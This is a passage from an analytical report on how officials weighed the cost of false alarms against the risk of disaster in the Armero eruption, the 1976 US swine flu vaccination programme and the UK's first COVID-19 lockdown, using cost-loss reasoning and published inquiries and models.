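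Geologists kept warning the authorities and the media in the weeks and days before the eruption, according to PreventionWeb's *Colombia*. But many residents knew little about the danger. PreventionWeb's *A lesson in vulnerability* quotes a woman in Armero who went to church for advice when ash began to fall on the town. The priest told her to "enjoy this beautiful show".

The main eruption began at 9:08 p.m. on 13 November. It was fairly small, but it melted part of the ice cap, and mudflows reached Armero about two and a half hours later. They killed roughly three-quarters of the town's inhabitants.

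### Fear of a false alarm and failed communication

Voight concludes that the government acted responsibly on the whole but was unwilling to accept the economic and political damage of an early evacuation or a false alarm. The scientists had correctly predicted what an eruption would do, but they could not say when it would happen. Because officials would not risk a false alarm, they depended on a precise last-minute warning that the scientists could not promise.

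Woo's criterion suggests that this was a serious misjudgement. Suppose officials had evacuated Armero after the explosion of 11 September and kept it empty until the eruption about two months later. If a mudflow would kill three-quarters of the people who stayed, the evacuation was worth its cost once the chance of such a mudflow in those two months passed about 0.9%. This calculation uses the same ratio of lives to income as for Vesuvius, so it allows for Colombia's lower incomes. The three-quarters figure comes from the disaster, but if officials had expected a mudflow to kill only a quarter of the residents, the threshold would still have been just 2.7%. It is hard to argue that the chance was lower than that, because the volcano was active, it had a record of deadly mudflows and a map showed the town in their path.

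Armero's people could have been saved without a long evacuation. In Guadeloupe, scientists feared that an eruption might begin with its deadliest explosion, so people had to leave beforehand. In Armero, people had two and a half hours after the eruption began, and they could reach higher ground on foot. If officials had arranged a reliable alarm and taught residents where to go, they could have stayed at home until the volcano erupted. This staged move would have been far cheaper than emptying the town for months. Some alarms might still have been false, since an eruption need not send a large mudflow towards Armero, but each would have meant only one night away from home. By the same calculation, leaving for a night was worth the lost income if the chance of the mudflow was at least 1 in 6,800. Even if a night's evacuation cost ten times that income, a chance of about 1 in 680 would have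 been enough to justify it.

Communication failed in those last hours. Evacuation orders were not carried out in time, and many people did not learn of the danger until the mud arrived. Voight points out that the eruption came two days before officials were due to review and improve Armero's emergency plan. Woo (2018) adds that the guerrilla war distracted the government and the army, and argues that many people might have lived if the government had been able to concentrate on the volcano.

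Fear of a false alarm best explains why officials did not evacuate Armero early. Poor preparation and communication explain why so few people escaped once the eruption had begun, and the same fear may have contributed to this, because officials who hesitate to alarm people are also less likely to rehearse an evacuation with them. Voight blames accumulated human error, including misjudgement and indecision, and believes Armero need not have had any victims.

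### Whether the first crisis influenced the second

Colombian officials had their own reasons to fear a false alarm in 1985. They would have had to house thousands of people for an unknown time and answer for the expense if the volcano stayed quiet. The costly evacuation of Guadeloupe nine years earlier may have made them more hesitant, but their fear of a false alarm is not evidence that it did. Volcanologists certainly knew about the earlier crisis, and some of them may have mentioned it. *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises* discusses both crises but does not link the evacuation to the Colombian officials' hesitation.

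## The 1976 swine flu vaccination programme

Five months before officials evacuated the towns around La Soufrière, the American government decided to vaccinate its whole population against a strain of influenza that had infected soldiers at one army camp. Vaccine takes months to make, so the government had to order it before anyone could know whether the virus would spread. It could have decided later whether to vaccinate people, but it committed to both steps at once.

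### An outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, came down with respiratory infections. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Most of the samples contained A/Victoria, the ordinary influenza of that winter. But on 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four men, including the one who had died.

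*The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) is the fullest history of what followed. Neustadt and Fineberg, a political scientist and a physician at Harvard, wrote it at the request of the next health secretary. They explain why the finding worried the CDC. The recruits seemed to have caught the virus from one another, not from pigs. Scientists believed a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 20 million people, including 500,000 in the United States. That virus had since largely disappeared from humans, so hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies against it. Leading experts also assumed that a pandemic follows whenever the virus's surface proteins change this much, as had happened in 1957 and 1968. Many expected the next one by about 1979.

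Investigators then looked for more cases. In all, 13 men at Fort Dix had fallen ill with swine flu, and blood tests suggested that the virus had infected many others without making them seriously ill. Neustadt and Fineberg put the number infected at up to 500, while Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, say more than 200. Nobody found the virus spreading between people anywhere else, whether in the towns around the base, in other army camps or, as far as the World Health Organization (WHO) could tell, in other countries. Even at Fort Dix, all new influenza cases were A/Victoria.

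### The egg deadline

David Sencer, then the CDC's director, and Donald Millar, who ran its vaccination programme, explain that manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished making the A/Victoria vaccine for the following winter. The roosters that fertilised the eggs were still alive, but if the industry slaughtered them as usual, it could not resume production for several months. The deadline for committing to a swine flu vaccine was therefore in late March.

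The CDC's advisory committee on immunisation met on 10 March. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, most of those present seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but they did not give these figures at the meeting. They agreed that manufacturers should make the vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it, but did not settle whether vaccination should follow automatically.

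Sencer settled the question in a memorandum he finished three days later. He wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and called the situation "go or no go". He argued that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". He recommended spending $134 million to buy vaccine for everyone and to immunise 213 million people between September and November.

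Officials described the danger in stronger terms as the news moved up through the government. When David Mathews, the secretary of health, education and welfare, asked how likely a pandemic was, his advisers told him the probability was unknown. The same day he wrote to the White House budget director that there would be a major epidemic and that, on current projections, the virus would kill a million Americans, although nobody at the advisory committee had predicted anything like this. The figure was roughly the death toll of 1918, doubled to allow for a larger population.

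President Gerald Ford discussed the plan with his staff on 22 March. They warned him that he could not gain from it politically, since people would blame him for wasting money if no pandemic came and for doing too little if one did. One aide thought Sencer's memorandum would leak if Ford turned the plan down, and called the memorandum "a gun to our head".

Two days later Ford met a group of scientists that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the two polio vaccines. He asked for a show of hands, and everyone supported going ahead. He asked for objections and heard none, though one expert later regretted keeping quiet. Ford then announced that the government would provide vaccine for "every man, woman, and child in the United States". Congress approved the money in April.

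### From the announcement to the suspension

In June, field trials showed that one dose of the vaccine did not work well for children. One type of vaccine gave many of them sore arms or fever, and the other did not protect them. Insurers then refused to cover the manufacturers, who would not bottle the vaccine without protection against lawsuits. In August, a deadly outbreak among veterans in Philadelphia briefly raised fears of swine flu, and Congress then made the federal government liable for most claims. The veterans turned out to have Legionnaires' disease, which was unknown at the time.

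Officials had hoped to start vaccinating in July but began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart conditions died soon after their injections at the same clinic in Pittsburgh. Nine states suspended vaccination for a few days. Millar pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die each day, so some were bound to die just after an injection. Neustadt and Fineberg think the CDC should have warned the states and the press of this beforehand.

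By the middle of December, more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any previous influenza season. There was still no pandemic. Only one new case, in Missouri, had no direct link to pigs.

In late November a doctor in Minnesota reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that causes paralysis and is occasionally fatal. Reports from other states followed, and a CDC survey suggested that the disorder was more common among vaccinated people. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. It later released some vaccine for people at high risk from other influenza strains, but never resumed mass vaccination.

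In January 1977 the CDC's figures suggested that vaccination made Guillain-Barré syndrome about eleven times more likely. A vaccinated person had about a 1 in 105,000 chance of developing the syndrome and a 1 in 2 million chance of dying from it. At those rates, about 380 of the 40 million people vaccinated would have developed it and 20 would have died, and the vaccine would account for most of these cases. Later studies also put the excess risk at roughly one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or somewhat less.

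The programme also damaged trust in public health officials, according to *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), an interview with Fineberg in WHO's journal. Joseph Califano, the health secretary in the next administration, had Sencer replaced as head of the CDC.

### Several decisions treated as one

Officials could have ordered the vaccine in March and decided later whether to store it or give it to people. The egg supply set a deadline for making the vaccine but not for vaccinating anyone. Neustadt and Fineberg's main criticism, in *Reflections*, the last chapter of their book, is that Sencer tied the decision to vaccinate to the short deadline for ordering the vaccine. This left everyone above him two weeks to consider the largest vaccination campaign in the country's history.

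His reasons were partly tactical. A second decision would have needed approval from a budget office that was suspicious of him and a White House in the middle of an election. He had also discussed with two colleagues how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. The White House did not want a second decision either. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, told Neustadt and Fineberg in an interview, "So why decide twice? Commit now and be done with it."

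They also criticise the refusal to state odds. Theodore Cooper, the government's chief health official under Mathews, once offered odds of "one to 99", but he and Sencer were otherwise proud of not putting numbers on a pandemic. Both men thought numbers without laboratory evidence were unscientific and would mislead laymen. But Mathews took "unknown" to mean he had to act. Without numbers, it was also easy to confuse the chance that the virus would spread with the chance that it would be as deadly as in 1918. If each was 2%, the chance of both would be 1 in 2,500.

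Odds would have helped later as well. Suppose officials had put the chance of a pandemic at 10% in March, and had thought that a pandemic virus would have an 80% chance of causing an outbreak somewhere by September. When September came without one, the chance should have fallen to about 2%:

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 0.022.

The dispute with the insurers had given officials three extra months to learn this, but they had no probability estimate to revise. As long as Cooper told Ford that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, Ford had no reason to change his mind.

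Officials also set no dates or conditions for reviewing the plan. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, later recommended doing so whenever officials must act on very limited scientific evidence. Sencer replied that officials had reconsidered the programme in June, July and December. In *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg accept only the December review as a possible example of such reconsideration. The earlier reviews could not work properly because nobody had written down the assumptions behind the original decision, such as one dose per person, no trouble over liability and wide public acceptance.

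One adviser, Reuel Stallones, explained the committee's reasoning with a table like the one at the start of this report. In his table, the only bad outcome was a pandemic without a vaccination programme. This treats a false alarm as harmless, so it would justify vaccinating everyone however unlikely a pandemic was.

### Alexander's question

Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, disagreed with this view. He thought doctors should be conservative about putting foreign material into people's bodies, "especially when you are talking about 200 million bodies". At the meeting on 10 March he asked at what point in the preparations and the spread of the disease officials would stop moving towards vaccination and stockpile the vaccine instead. According to Harold Schmeck, a *New York Times* reporter who was there, nobody answered.

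Neustadt and Fineberg turn this into a question for any such plan: what evidence would make its supporters change course, when, and to what? They recommend it to officials whose experts will not give probabilities, because the experts can answer it without numbers. The answer also provides a trigger for action. In *Reflections* they suggest that Sencer could have planned for mass vaccination to start automatically after a second outbreak of a stated size, without having to ask the budget office for permission again.

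Alexander had more or less answered the question himself in a letter to Sencer that April. He agreed with making the vaccine but recommended holding it back unless there was another swine flu outbreak. He would drop his objection if significant outbreaks occurred by September in the United States or the southern hemisphere. None did, so under his rule the CDC would have kept the vaccine in storage instead of giving it to 40 million people who turned out not to need it.

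But Alexander spoke so mildly at the meeting that some members hardly remembered his point, and the White House did not invite him to meet Ford. Sabin took up the idea in June, after three more months without a case. He wanted the government to train volunteers across the country who could vaccinate a whole area within a day or two.

### Would a stockpile have worked in time?

Storing the vaccine would have been an unusual staged move because the first stage cost the most. About $100 million of the $134 million was for the vaccine itself. In a staff study printed by Neustadt and Fineberg, the CDC estimated that storing it for a year and restarting the programme later would cost another $7–8 million. A stockpile would therefore have saved little money, but nobody would have risked side effects unless the virus came back.

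The CDC rejected a stockpile because it expected influenza to spread faster than teams could vaccinate people. Its study assumed that officials would vaccinate high-risk groups in the autumn and store vaccine for the general population. After a new outbreak, officials would need two to four weeks to hire and train staff, then about seven weeks to vaccinate 160 million people with 4,000 jet injectors, which deliver vaccine without a needle. Immunity would take another two weeks to develop, so the last people vaccinated would be protected 11 to 13 weeks after the signal to start.

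The study compared this with the two most recent pandemics:

| Weeks after scientists first isolated the virus | 1957 | 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| First outbreak among American civilians | 3 | 7 |
| Outbreaks in at least a third of the states | 10 | 12 |
| Peak of the epidemic | 14 | 15 |

A stockpile could not have prevented the first outbreaks. To protect everyone before the virus reached a third of the states, teams would have had to finish vaccinating within 8 to 10 weeks, about a week sooner than the CDC thought possible. The CDC concluded there was no acceptable alternative to vaccinating everyone in advance.

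The study's own figures support a less gloomy conclusion. Even on the slowest schedule, everyone would have been immune by week 13, before either pandemic peaked, and most people earlier. The study also assumed that clinics would close one day a week during a national emergency. Keeping them open would have saved about a week. Some sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and completed the vaccinations within two months if swine flu had reappeared, and one thought his state could do it in six weeks.

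These claims may be too optimistic. The plan required about 23 million vaccinations a week, but the real programme managed only 6.4 million in its best week. At that rate, vaccinating 160 million people would take 25 weeks. People would have been much keener to get the vaccine during a pandemic, but clinics would also have had more sick staff and larger crowds. The CDC also had not allowed for the time needed to confirm a new outbreak. A stockpile would probably have protected many people before the peak, but fewer than early vaccination would have.

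That loss can be compared with the harm from the vaccine. Suppose a pandemic would kill 33,000 Americans, as the CDC estimated for 1968–69. Vaccinating everyone in advance would prevent half of these deaths, or 16,500, and using a stockpile would prevent 11,000. Early vaccination would then save 5,500 more lives if the pandemic came. But on the January 1977 figures, giving the vaccine to 200 million people would mean about 100 deaths from Guillain-Barré syndrome whether it came or not. Early vaccination saves more lives than the stockpile when

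5,500*p* > 100, so *p* > 1.8%.

If the chance of a pandemic was 10% in March, vaccinating early would have saved more lives on average than waiting. If the chance had fallen to 2% by September, the two policies would have saved almost the same number, and the roughly 1,900 cases of paralysis associated with early vaccination would be a strong reason to wait. A deadlier virus or a stockpile that was slower to deploy would favour early vaccination.

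This calculation was impossible in 1976 because nobody knew how often the vaccine would cause the syndrome. But Michael Hattwick, who ran the CDC's surveillance of side effects, expected some neurological complications and thought this syndrome was a likely one. The CDC could therefore have counted an unknown but rare harm among the drawbacks of vaccinating early.

### Sencer and Millar's defence

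Thirty years later, Sencer and Millar still thought the government had been right to put protection first. "When lives are at stake," they wrote, "it is better to err on the side of overreaction than underreaction." In every earlier pandemic, manufacturers had identified the strain too late to make much vaccine, but this time they had a chance to be early. The armed forces had used vaccines containing a related strain for years without any documented harm. A quiet spring was not very reassuring, because in 1918 the widespread epidemics of late summer had come several months after an early outbreak at an army base in Kansas.

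Alexander had used the history of 1918 to argue the opposite, since a gap of several months would also give officials time to use a stockpile. Both arguments are reasonable. The gap was a good reason to have vaccine ready, because it shows that the virus might return after a quiet period, but it also suggests that the country might get a warning first.

Sencer and Millar's argument about money is sound. They put the direct cost at $137 million, or less than $500 million in 2006 prices. If the programme would have prevented 16,500 deaths in a pandemic, and the chance of a pandemic was only 2%, it would have saved 330 lives on average at about $415,000 each, or at most about $1.5 million in 2006 prices. American agencies often spend more than that to save a life, so even at 2%, the lowest probability the advisers had in mind, the programme was a sensible gamble compared with doing nothing.

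Sencer and Millar also point out that if swine flu had been spreading in December, the benefit of the vaccine would have far outweighed the small risk of paralysis. This is true, but it supports Alexander's case as much as theirs, because he wanted to wait until the virus was spreading before exposing people to the risk. They concede that the decision to begin vaccinating because of Fort Dix alone deserves serious debate. They are more critical of Ford's announcement and televised vaccination for making a medical decision look political, and they add that a programme launched by a president is harder to change or stop.

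Their account of the 1918 comparison is less convincing. They write that the CDC deliberately played it down and that a member of Mathews's staff raised it with the White House. But Sencer's memorandum listed as its second fact that the new virus was related to the one that caused the 1918–19 pandemic, and put the American death toll from that pandemic at 450,000.

### Why the World Health Organization waited

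WHO looked at the same evidence and did not recommend mass vaccination. Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, finds that WHO had at first agreed with the Americans about the danger. It sent three observers to the meeting on 10 March, one of whom said it was probably safest to go ahead with a vaccine. After Ford's announcement, an unnamed WHO official told reporters that the plan was a surprise. American officials put pressure on WHO, which publicly endorsed the programme the next day. But it also began to describe the virus in milder terms, stressing that the swine flu cases at Fort Dix had been no more severe than the others.

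In April, experts from more than a dozen countries met in Geneva and advised governments to wait and see. Dehner attributes this mainly to limits on vaccine production. Most WHO members could not make enough vaccine from killed virus, and the experts feared that some would rush to use live-virus vaccines that were not yet stable. The advice is therefore little guide to what a country with its own vaccine factories should have done.

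Dehner argues that WHO's policy of waiting would have failed in a pandemic, although it appeared wise when none came. The policy depended on detecting the virus quickly, and surveillance was poor or non-existent in much of the developing world. In 1957 and 1968 the epidemics peaked before any country could vaccinate enough people, and he thinks this would have happened again.

Some governments chose a middle course. Neustadt and Fineberg report that Britain set up a small stockpile and a programme for high-risk groups, while Canada's advisers recommended vaccinating about half the population, leaving out healthy children and most people between 40 and 65.

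### The pandemic of 2009

In April 2009, scientists found another new swine flu virus, in Mexico and the United States. This one spread, and WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June. The American government made its decisions in stages, rather than all at once as in 1976. In May it paid manufacturers to prepare vaccine in bulk and test it, without yet deciding whether to vaccinate anyone. Trials ran over the summer, and advisers chose which groups should be vaccinated first, including pregnant women, children and health workers. Vaccination began in early October.

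The stages gave officials time to learn about the virus and the vaccine, but the vaccine still arrived too late. American cases peaked in late October, when most people who wanted an injection could not yet get one. The main cause was slow production, since the government had ordered the vaccine within weeks of the virus's discovery. So 2009 did not test Alexander's stockpile, which would have been full before the virus began to spread.

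The pandemic was milder than many had feared, and critics accused WHO of exaggerating it, some alleging it did so to enrich drug companies. Several European governments had ordered two doses a person before trials showed that one was enough for most adults, and they ended up with large surpluses. Fineberg chaired the international committee that reviewed WHO's response. The committee reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence that commercial interests influenced WHO's decisions, and held that critics should judge those decisions by what was known at the time.

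The committee criticised WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret, which had fed the suspicions, and for having no consistent way to describe the pandemic's severity. WHO's alert phases depended on how far a virus had spread, so a mild pandemic and a deadly one would both reach the highest phase. The committee recommended measuring severity separately and warned that the world was ill prepared for a severe pandemic.

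## The first COVID-19 lockdowns

A severe pandemic came nine years after that committee reported. In 1976 American officials had to guess whether a new virus would spread at all, but by March 2020 the British government could see that COVID-19 was filling hospitals in northern Italy. It did not know how many people in Britain already had the virus or what share of them would die, and the virus would spread further while officials found out.

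### From the first estimates to the stay-at-home order

Some of the most important facts were available early. In January Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in Edinburgh, emailed Scotland's chief medical officer to warn that the early figures implied at least half the population would catch the virus and overwhelm the health service. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later questioned him about his emails. On 11 February a group at Imperial College London estimated that about 1% of infected people died. At that rate, about 530,000 people would die if 80% of Britain's 66 million people caught the virus.

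The government's modelling committee did not report its own agreed estimate until March. Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial group, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the committee and SAGE, the main scientific advisory group, wanted comparable estimates from several independent teams. He said this caution caused delays. Such checks catch mistakes, but officials could have planned around a provisional estimate of 1% while they waited.

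| Date in 2020 | What advisers knew or believed | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February | About 1% of infected people may die | Tried to contain the virus by tracing the contacts of known cases |
| 3 March | 51 confirmed cases | Published a plan to contain the virus, then delay its spread |
| 12 March | 590 confirmed cases, and perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 infections | Asked people with a new cough or fever to stay at home for a week, and stopped most testing outside hospitals |
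| 13 March | The true number of cases is several times higher than they had thought | Began to reconsider its plan |
| 16 March | Milder measures would still overwhelm hospitals | Advised everyone to avoid unnecessary contact, and whole households to isolate if one member fell ill |
| 20 March | Intensive care admissions are rising fast | Closed schools to most pupils, and shut pubs, restaurants and gyms |
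| 23 March | Infections are doubling faster than they had thought, and London's hospitals may soon be full | Ordered people to stay at home |

England had about 4,000 intensive care beds. On 16 March the Imperial group published Report 9, its best-known paper, which estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if nobody did anything to slow the virus. Report 9 estimated that the best mix of milder measures would halve the deaths, but patients would still need about eight times as many intensive care beds as hospitals could provide. It concluded that the country had to suppress the virus, possibly until there was a vaccine, which could take 18 months or more.

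Advisers knew least about the size of the outbreak. On 12 March Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, put the number of infections at 5,000 to 10,000. Five days later he told MPs that 55,000 was a reasonable estimate. Most of the increase in his estimate came from better information.

Advisers also underestimated how fast the virus was spreading. In mid-March they thought infections were doubling every five or six days. Ferguson later estimated that they were doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days. Infections that double every four days grow about elevenfold in two weeks, compared with about sixfold if they double every five and a half days.

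People still dispute whether ministers ignored advice to lock down or received it late. According to the science blog julesandjames (2023), Vallance wrongly told a parliamentary committee that SAGE had recommended a lockdown on 16 or 18 March. The blog's evidence is that he linked this advice to a corrected doubling time, which SAGE's minutes record only on 23 March. SAGE did tell ministers on 16 March to increase social distancing, though not to order everyone to stay at home.

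### Why the government waited

Advisers at first wanted to slow the epidemic without stopping it. They reasoned that if strict measures kept most people from catching the virus, hardly anyone would be immune when the measures ended, and a second wave might arrive in winter, when hospitals are busiest. SAGE's minutes of 13 March record unanimous agreement that suppressing the virus completely would cause a second peak. They expected milder measures, timed to have most effect near the peak, to spread the cases out while immunity built up.

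The fear of a second wave was reasonable, and one did come that autumn. But the plan required advisers to know how close the peak was, and their data were several days old. When infections double every four days, a week's delay more than triples them, while starting a week early adds a week of disruption. Since advisers could not time the start accurately, they had good reason to risk starting too early rather than too late.

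Another worry was that people would tire of restrictions. On 9 March Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, warned that if the government acted too early, people would get fatigued and find the measures hard to sustain. More than 600 behavioural scientists soon signed an open letter asking for the evidence. Most people did obey the restrictions. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, published in November 2025, found that the "Stay At Home" campaign was effective at maximising compliance. Even if people could bear restrictions for only a limited time, that was a reason to keep them short, and waiting for more infections was likely to make them longer.

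Advisers also hesitated to give up on containment. According to the BBC, the Inquiry found that containment had failed by 12 March, but that experts did not advise a change because they did not know how widely the virus had spread. Whitty did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment.

Some scientists were already trying to speed up the response. According to evidence heard by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Ferguson sent a Downing Street adviser a paper called "Timing and triggering of non-pharmaceutical interventions" on 10 March and was extremely keen for the prime minister to see it. A trigger agreed in February, such as a set number of intensive care patients with no link to travel, might have avoided some of the argument in March, but only if hospitals had been testing enough patients to detect that it had been met.

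### Ioannidis and Lipsitch on acting without data

In the same week, two epidemiologists debated in the American health publication STAT whether anyone knew enough to justify such measures. Ioannidis (2020), in *A fiasco in the making?*, warned that the pandemic might be "a once-in-a-century evidence fiasco". Countries were mostly testing people who were very ill, so nobody knew how many mild cases they were missing, and the reported death rates were probably far too high.

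He thought the best evidence came from the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship whose passengers had been quarantined together and nearly all tested. About 1% of those infected had died, but they were mostly elderly. Adjusting for the ages of Americans gave a death rate of 0.125%. Since this estimate rested on only seven deaths, and some of the passengers might die later, he considered anything from 0.05% to 1% reasonable. If the true rate was at the low end, he thought locking down the world might be "totally irrational".

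Ioannidis objected that governments were taking measures of unknown benefit without knowing how long they could keep them up, or what months of lockdown would do to the economy, society and mental health. He did not claim that the virus was harmless, and he accepted the idea of spreading cases out to protect hospitals, but he pointed out that weak measures might keep hospitals overwhelmed for longer. He wanted countries to test random samples of their populations repeatedly, so that they would know whether the measures were worth continuing.

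Lipsitch (2020), in *We know enough now to act decisively against Covid-19*, replied the next day. He agreed that the data were poor and that the United States had tested far too few people, but he thought two facts were enough to justify acting. The number of severe cases had become frightening wherever the virus had spread freely, whatever the exact death rate, and it would keep growing exponentially without control measures. People who needed intensive care had typically caught the virus about three weeks earlier, so by the time a city's hospitals filled, many of the patients who would need care over the next several weeks were already infected.

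A week before, at a Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health press conference, Lipsitch had said that every place in the United States had either found many cases or not looked for them. He thought a low count was no reason to wait in a place that had hardly tested anyone. He saw strict distancing as a way to allow time to expand testing and hospital capacity and to find other ways of controlling the virus, and did not think it could go on indefinitely.

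Their disagreement looks smaller under the cost-loss rule. If 60% of Britain's population caught the virus, a death rate of 0.05% would mean about 20,000 deaths, roughly as many as in a bad influenza winter, and a rate of 1% would mean about 400,000. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should expect 210,000 deaths on average, so not knowing the death rate was a weak argument against acting. It was a better argument for Ioannidis's other proposal, random testing, which was cheap and could be done at the same time.

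If a government had waited two weeks for survey results before acting, infections would have grown about elevenfold. It could instead have imposed restrictions first and relaxed them if the survey was reassuring. A lockdown is therefore partly a *reversible move*, though lifting it does not restore lost income or schooling. Ioannidis was right that governments had thought little about how to end one.

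Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, estimate that the death rate in England was about 1% early in the first wave, near the top of his range. This doesn't prove his range was unreasonable in March. The stronger evidence against his caution was the state of Italy's hospitals, which everyone could already see.

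### Estimates of what a week's delay cost

If infections double every four days, they multiply by about 3.4 in a week. Imposing the same measures a week earlier should therefore reduce infections by about 70%, as long as people respond in the same way.

Knock and colleagues, a team at Imperial that included Ferguson, modelled the virus in care homes and the wider community in each of England's seven health regions. They fitted the model to records of deaths, hospital patients and test results, and let the rate of transmission change around the dates of government announcements. Then they reran the model with the measures introduced a week earlier. In this version, deaths in the first wave fell by 23,000, from 48,600 to 25,600. The uncertainty range for the lower figure was 15,900 to 38,400, so the reduction could have been anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000.

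*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* uses a simpler model of confirmed cases in England up to 1 June. In this model, locking down a week earlier would have meant 74% fewer cases and about 34,000 fewer deaths. It would also have cut the full lockdown from 69 days to 35, because the country would have started with fewer infections and needed less time to bring them down to the level it actually reached on 1 June. If this is roughly right, there was no trade-off between lives and freedom in that week, because waiting made the lockdown about five weeks longer.

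Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University built a model of US counties linked by people travelling between them. They used reported cases and deaths to estimate how much transmission fell in each county after 15 March, then simulated the same reductions a week earlier. In the version they released in May 2020, they estimated that this would have prevented about 36,000 deaths by 3 May, more than half of those recorded by then. Moving the reductions two weeks earlier would have prevented about 54,000.

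These studies probably overstate the harm done by delay, for two reasons. They assume that people would have changed their behaviour just as much a week earlier, when fewer had died and the news from Italy was less alarming. They also count deaths only up to the spring or early summer. People who escaped infection in the first wave could still catch the virus in the second, so an earlier lockdown might only have postponed some of these deaths. Postponing them would still have been very valuable, since doctors learned to treat the disease better and vaccination began that December, but in March nobody could be sure that either would happen.

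### What the 23,000 figure refers to

The Inquiry's report on core decision-making, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), gave the Imperial estimate much more prominence. It summed up the four British governments' response as "too little, too late". Its executive summary said modelling had "established" that a mandatory lockdown on or just after 16 March would have reduced deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000.

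In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation said in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that "established" overstated how certain a model's results can be, though it did not dispute that the lockdown should have come earlier. It had also learned from Ferguson that the model moved the voluntary measures a week earlier, along with the lockdown. The estimate of 23,000 lives saved therefore depends on the government advising people to avoid contact on 9 March and ordering them to stay at home on 16 March. Going straight to a lockdown on 16 March would have saved fewer people, because infections would have grown unchecked for the previous week.

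Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepts the first criticism in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*. He admits that "established" was too definite and says the Inquiry now checks its summaries more carefully. On the second, he replies that the published paper did not make its assumption clear and that the wider finding does not depend on one model, because witnesses broadly agreed that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. That is a fair defence of the finding, but the number is still attributed to the wrong policy.

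Other critics went further. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. The regulator's letter supports their criticism of the presentation, but it does not support the conclusion that an earlier lockdown would have saved no lives.

### Were infections already falling?

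Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, has challenged the idea that the lockdown turned the epidemic around. Deaths in English hospitals peaked on 8 April, and people who died had usually caught the virus a little over three weeks earlier. Counting back puts the peak in infections around the middle of March, before the order to stay at home. The delay varies from person to person, so Wood used the full distribution of delays to estimate the pattern of infections that best explained the daily deaths. He found that infections were probably falling before the lockdown began. In Sweden, which never ordered people to stay at home, they began to fall only a day or two later.

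Knock and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. In their model, only the national lockdown brought the reproduction number, *R*, consistently below 1. *R* is the average number of people each infected person infects, so an epidemic shrinks when it is below 1. Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, rebuilt the model to find out why. The original lets transmission change direction only at 12 chosen dates, mostly those of government decisions. They replaced this with a smooth curve that could change direction at any time to fit the data, and corrected two of the time delays. In the rebuilt model, *R* probably fell below 1 some days before the lockdown. They conclude that the model is not a sound basis for estimating how many people would have died under a different timetable.

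There are good replies to this. A smooth curve can spread a sudden drop over several days, so that it seems to start too early, although Wood and Wit let the smoothness vary over time and checked that the smoothing did not cause their result. The dates are also very close together. If the typical delay between infection and death were a few days shorter than Wood assumed, for example because many victims were already frail and caught the virus in hospital, the peak would move towards 23 March.

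Even if *R* had fallen below 1 by then, the lockdown could still have saved many lives by pushing it lower. With about six days between one infection and the next, the number of new infections halves in about 39 days when *R* is 0.9 and in about 12 days when it is 0.7. Wood and Wit say that their result does not mean lockdowns had no effect.

Almost everything changed within about ten days. The Premier League suspended football on 13 March. Many employers sent staff home, and frightened people stopped going out before anyone required them to. In quick succession, the government issued official advice, closed schools and pubs, and ordered people to stay at home. Deaths from infections caught on the same day are spread over weeks, so death figures cannot show clearly which of these steps had the most effect.

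Places that acted at different times offer a better test. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, economists at the University of Chicago, compared visits to American businesses on either side of boundaries where one local government had ordered people to stay at home and its neighbour had not. Visits fell by 60% overall, but the orders accounted for only 7 percentage points of that, and most people who stayed away did so by choice. The study measured visits rather than infections, though, and the orders may have had more effect on parties or workplaces.

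An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) cites a review of many studies in which lockdowns reduced COVID deaths by only about 3% on average, and calls the Inquiry's 48% figure "simply not credible". But the 3% compares stricter policies with milder ones like Sweden's, not with doing nothing, and it averages over countries that acted at different stages, so it is consistent with large gains from starting any effective measure a week earlier.

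Infections may already have been falling on 23 March, but ministers could not have known that, because patients infected after the advice of 16 March were only beginning to reach hospital. Waiting two more weeks to see whether the advice had worked risked another elevenfold increase if it had not. Given what ministers knew that day, the Inquiry is right to reject the criticism that the governments were wrong to impose the lockdown.

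### What the lockdown cost

British economic output fell by 10.3% in 2020, according to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. By April the Treasury was describing the economy as "effectively in hibernation". But the virus would have damaged the economy even without lockdown orders, as the empty American shops suggest.

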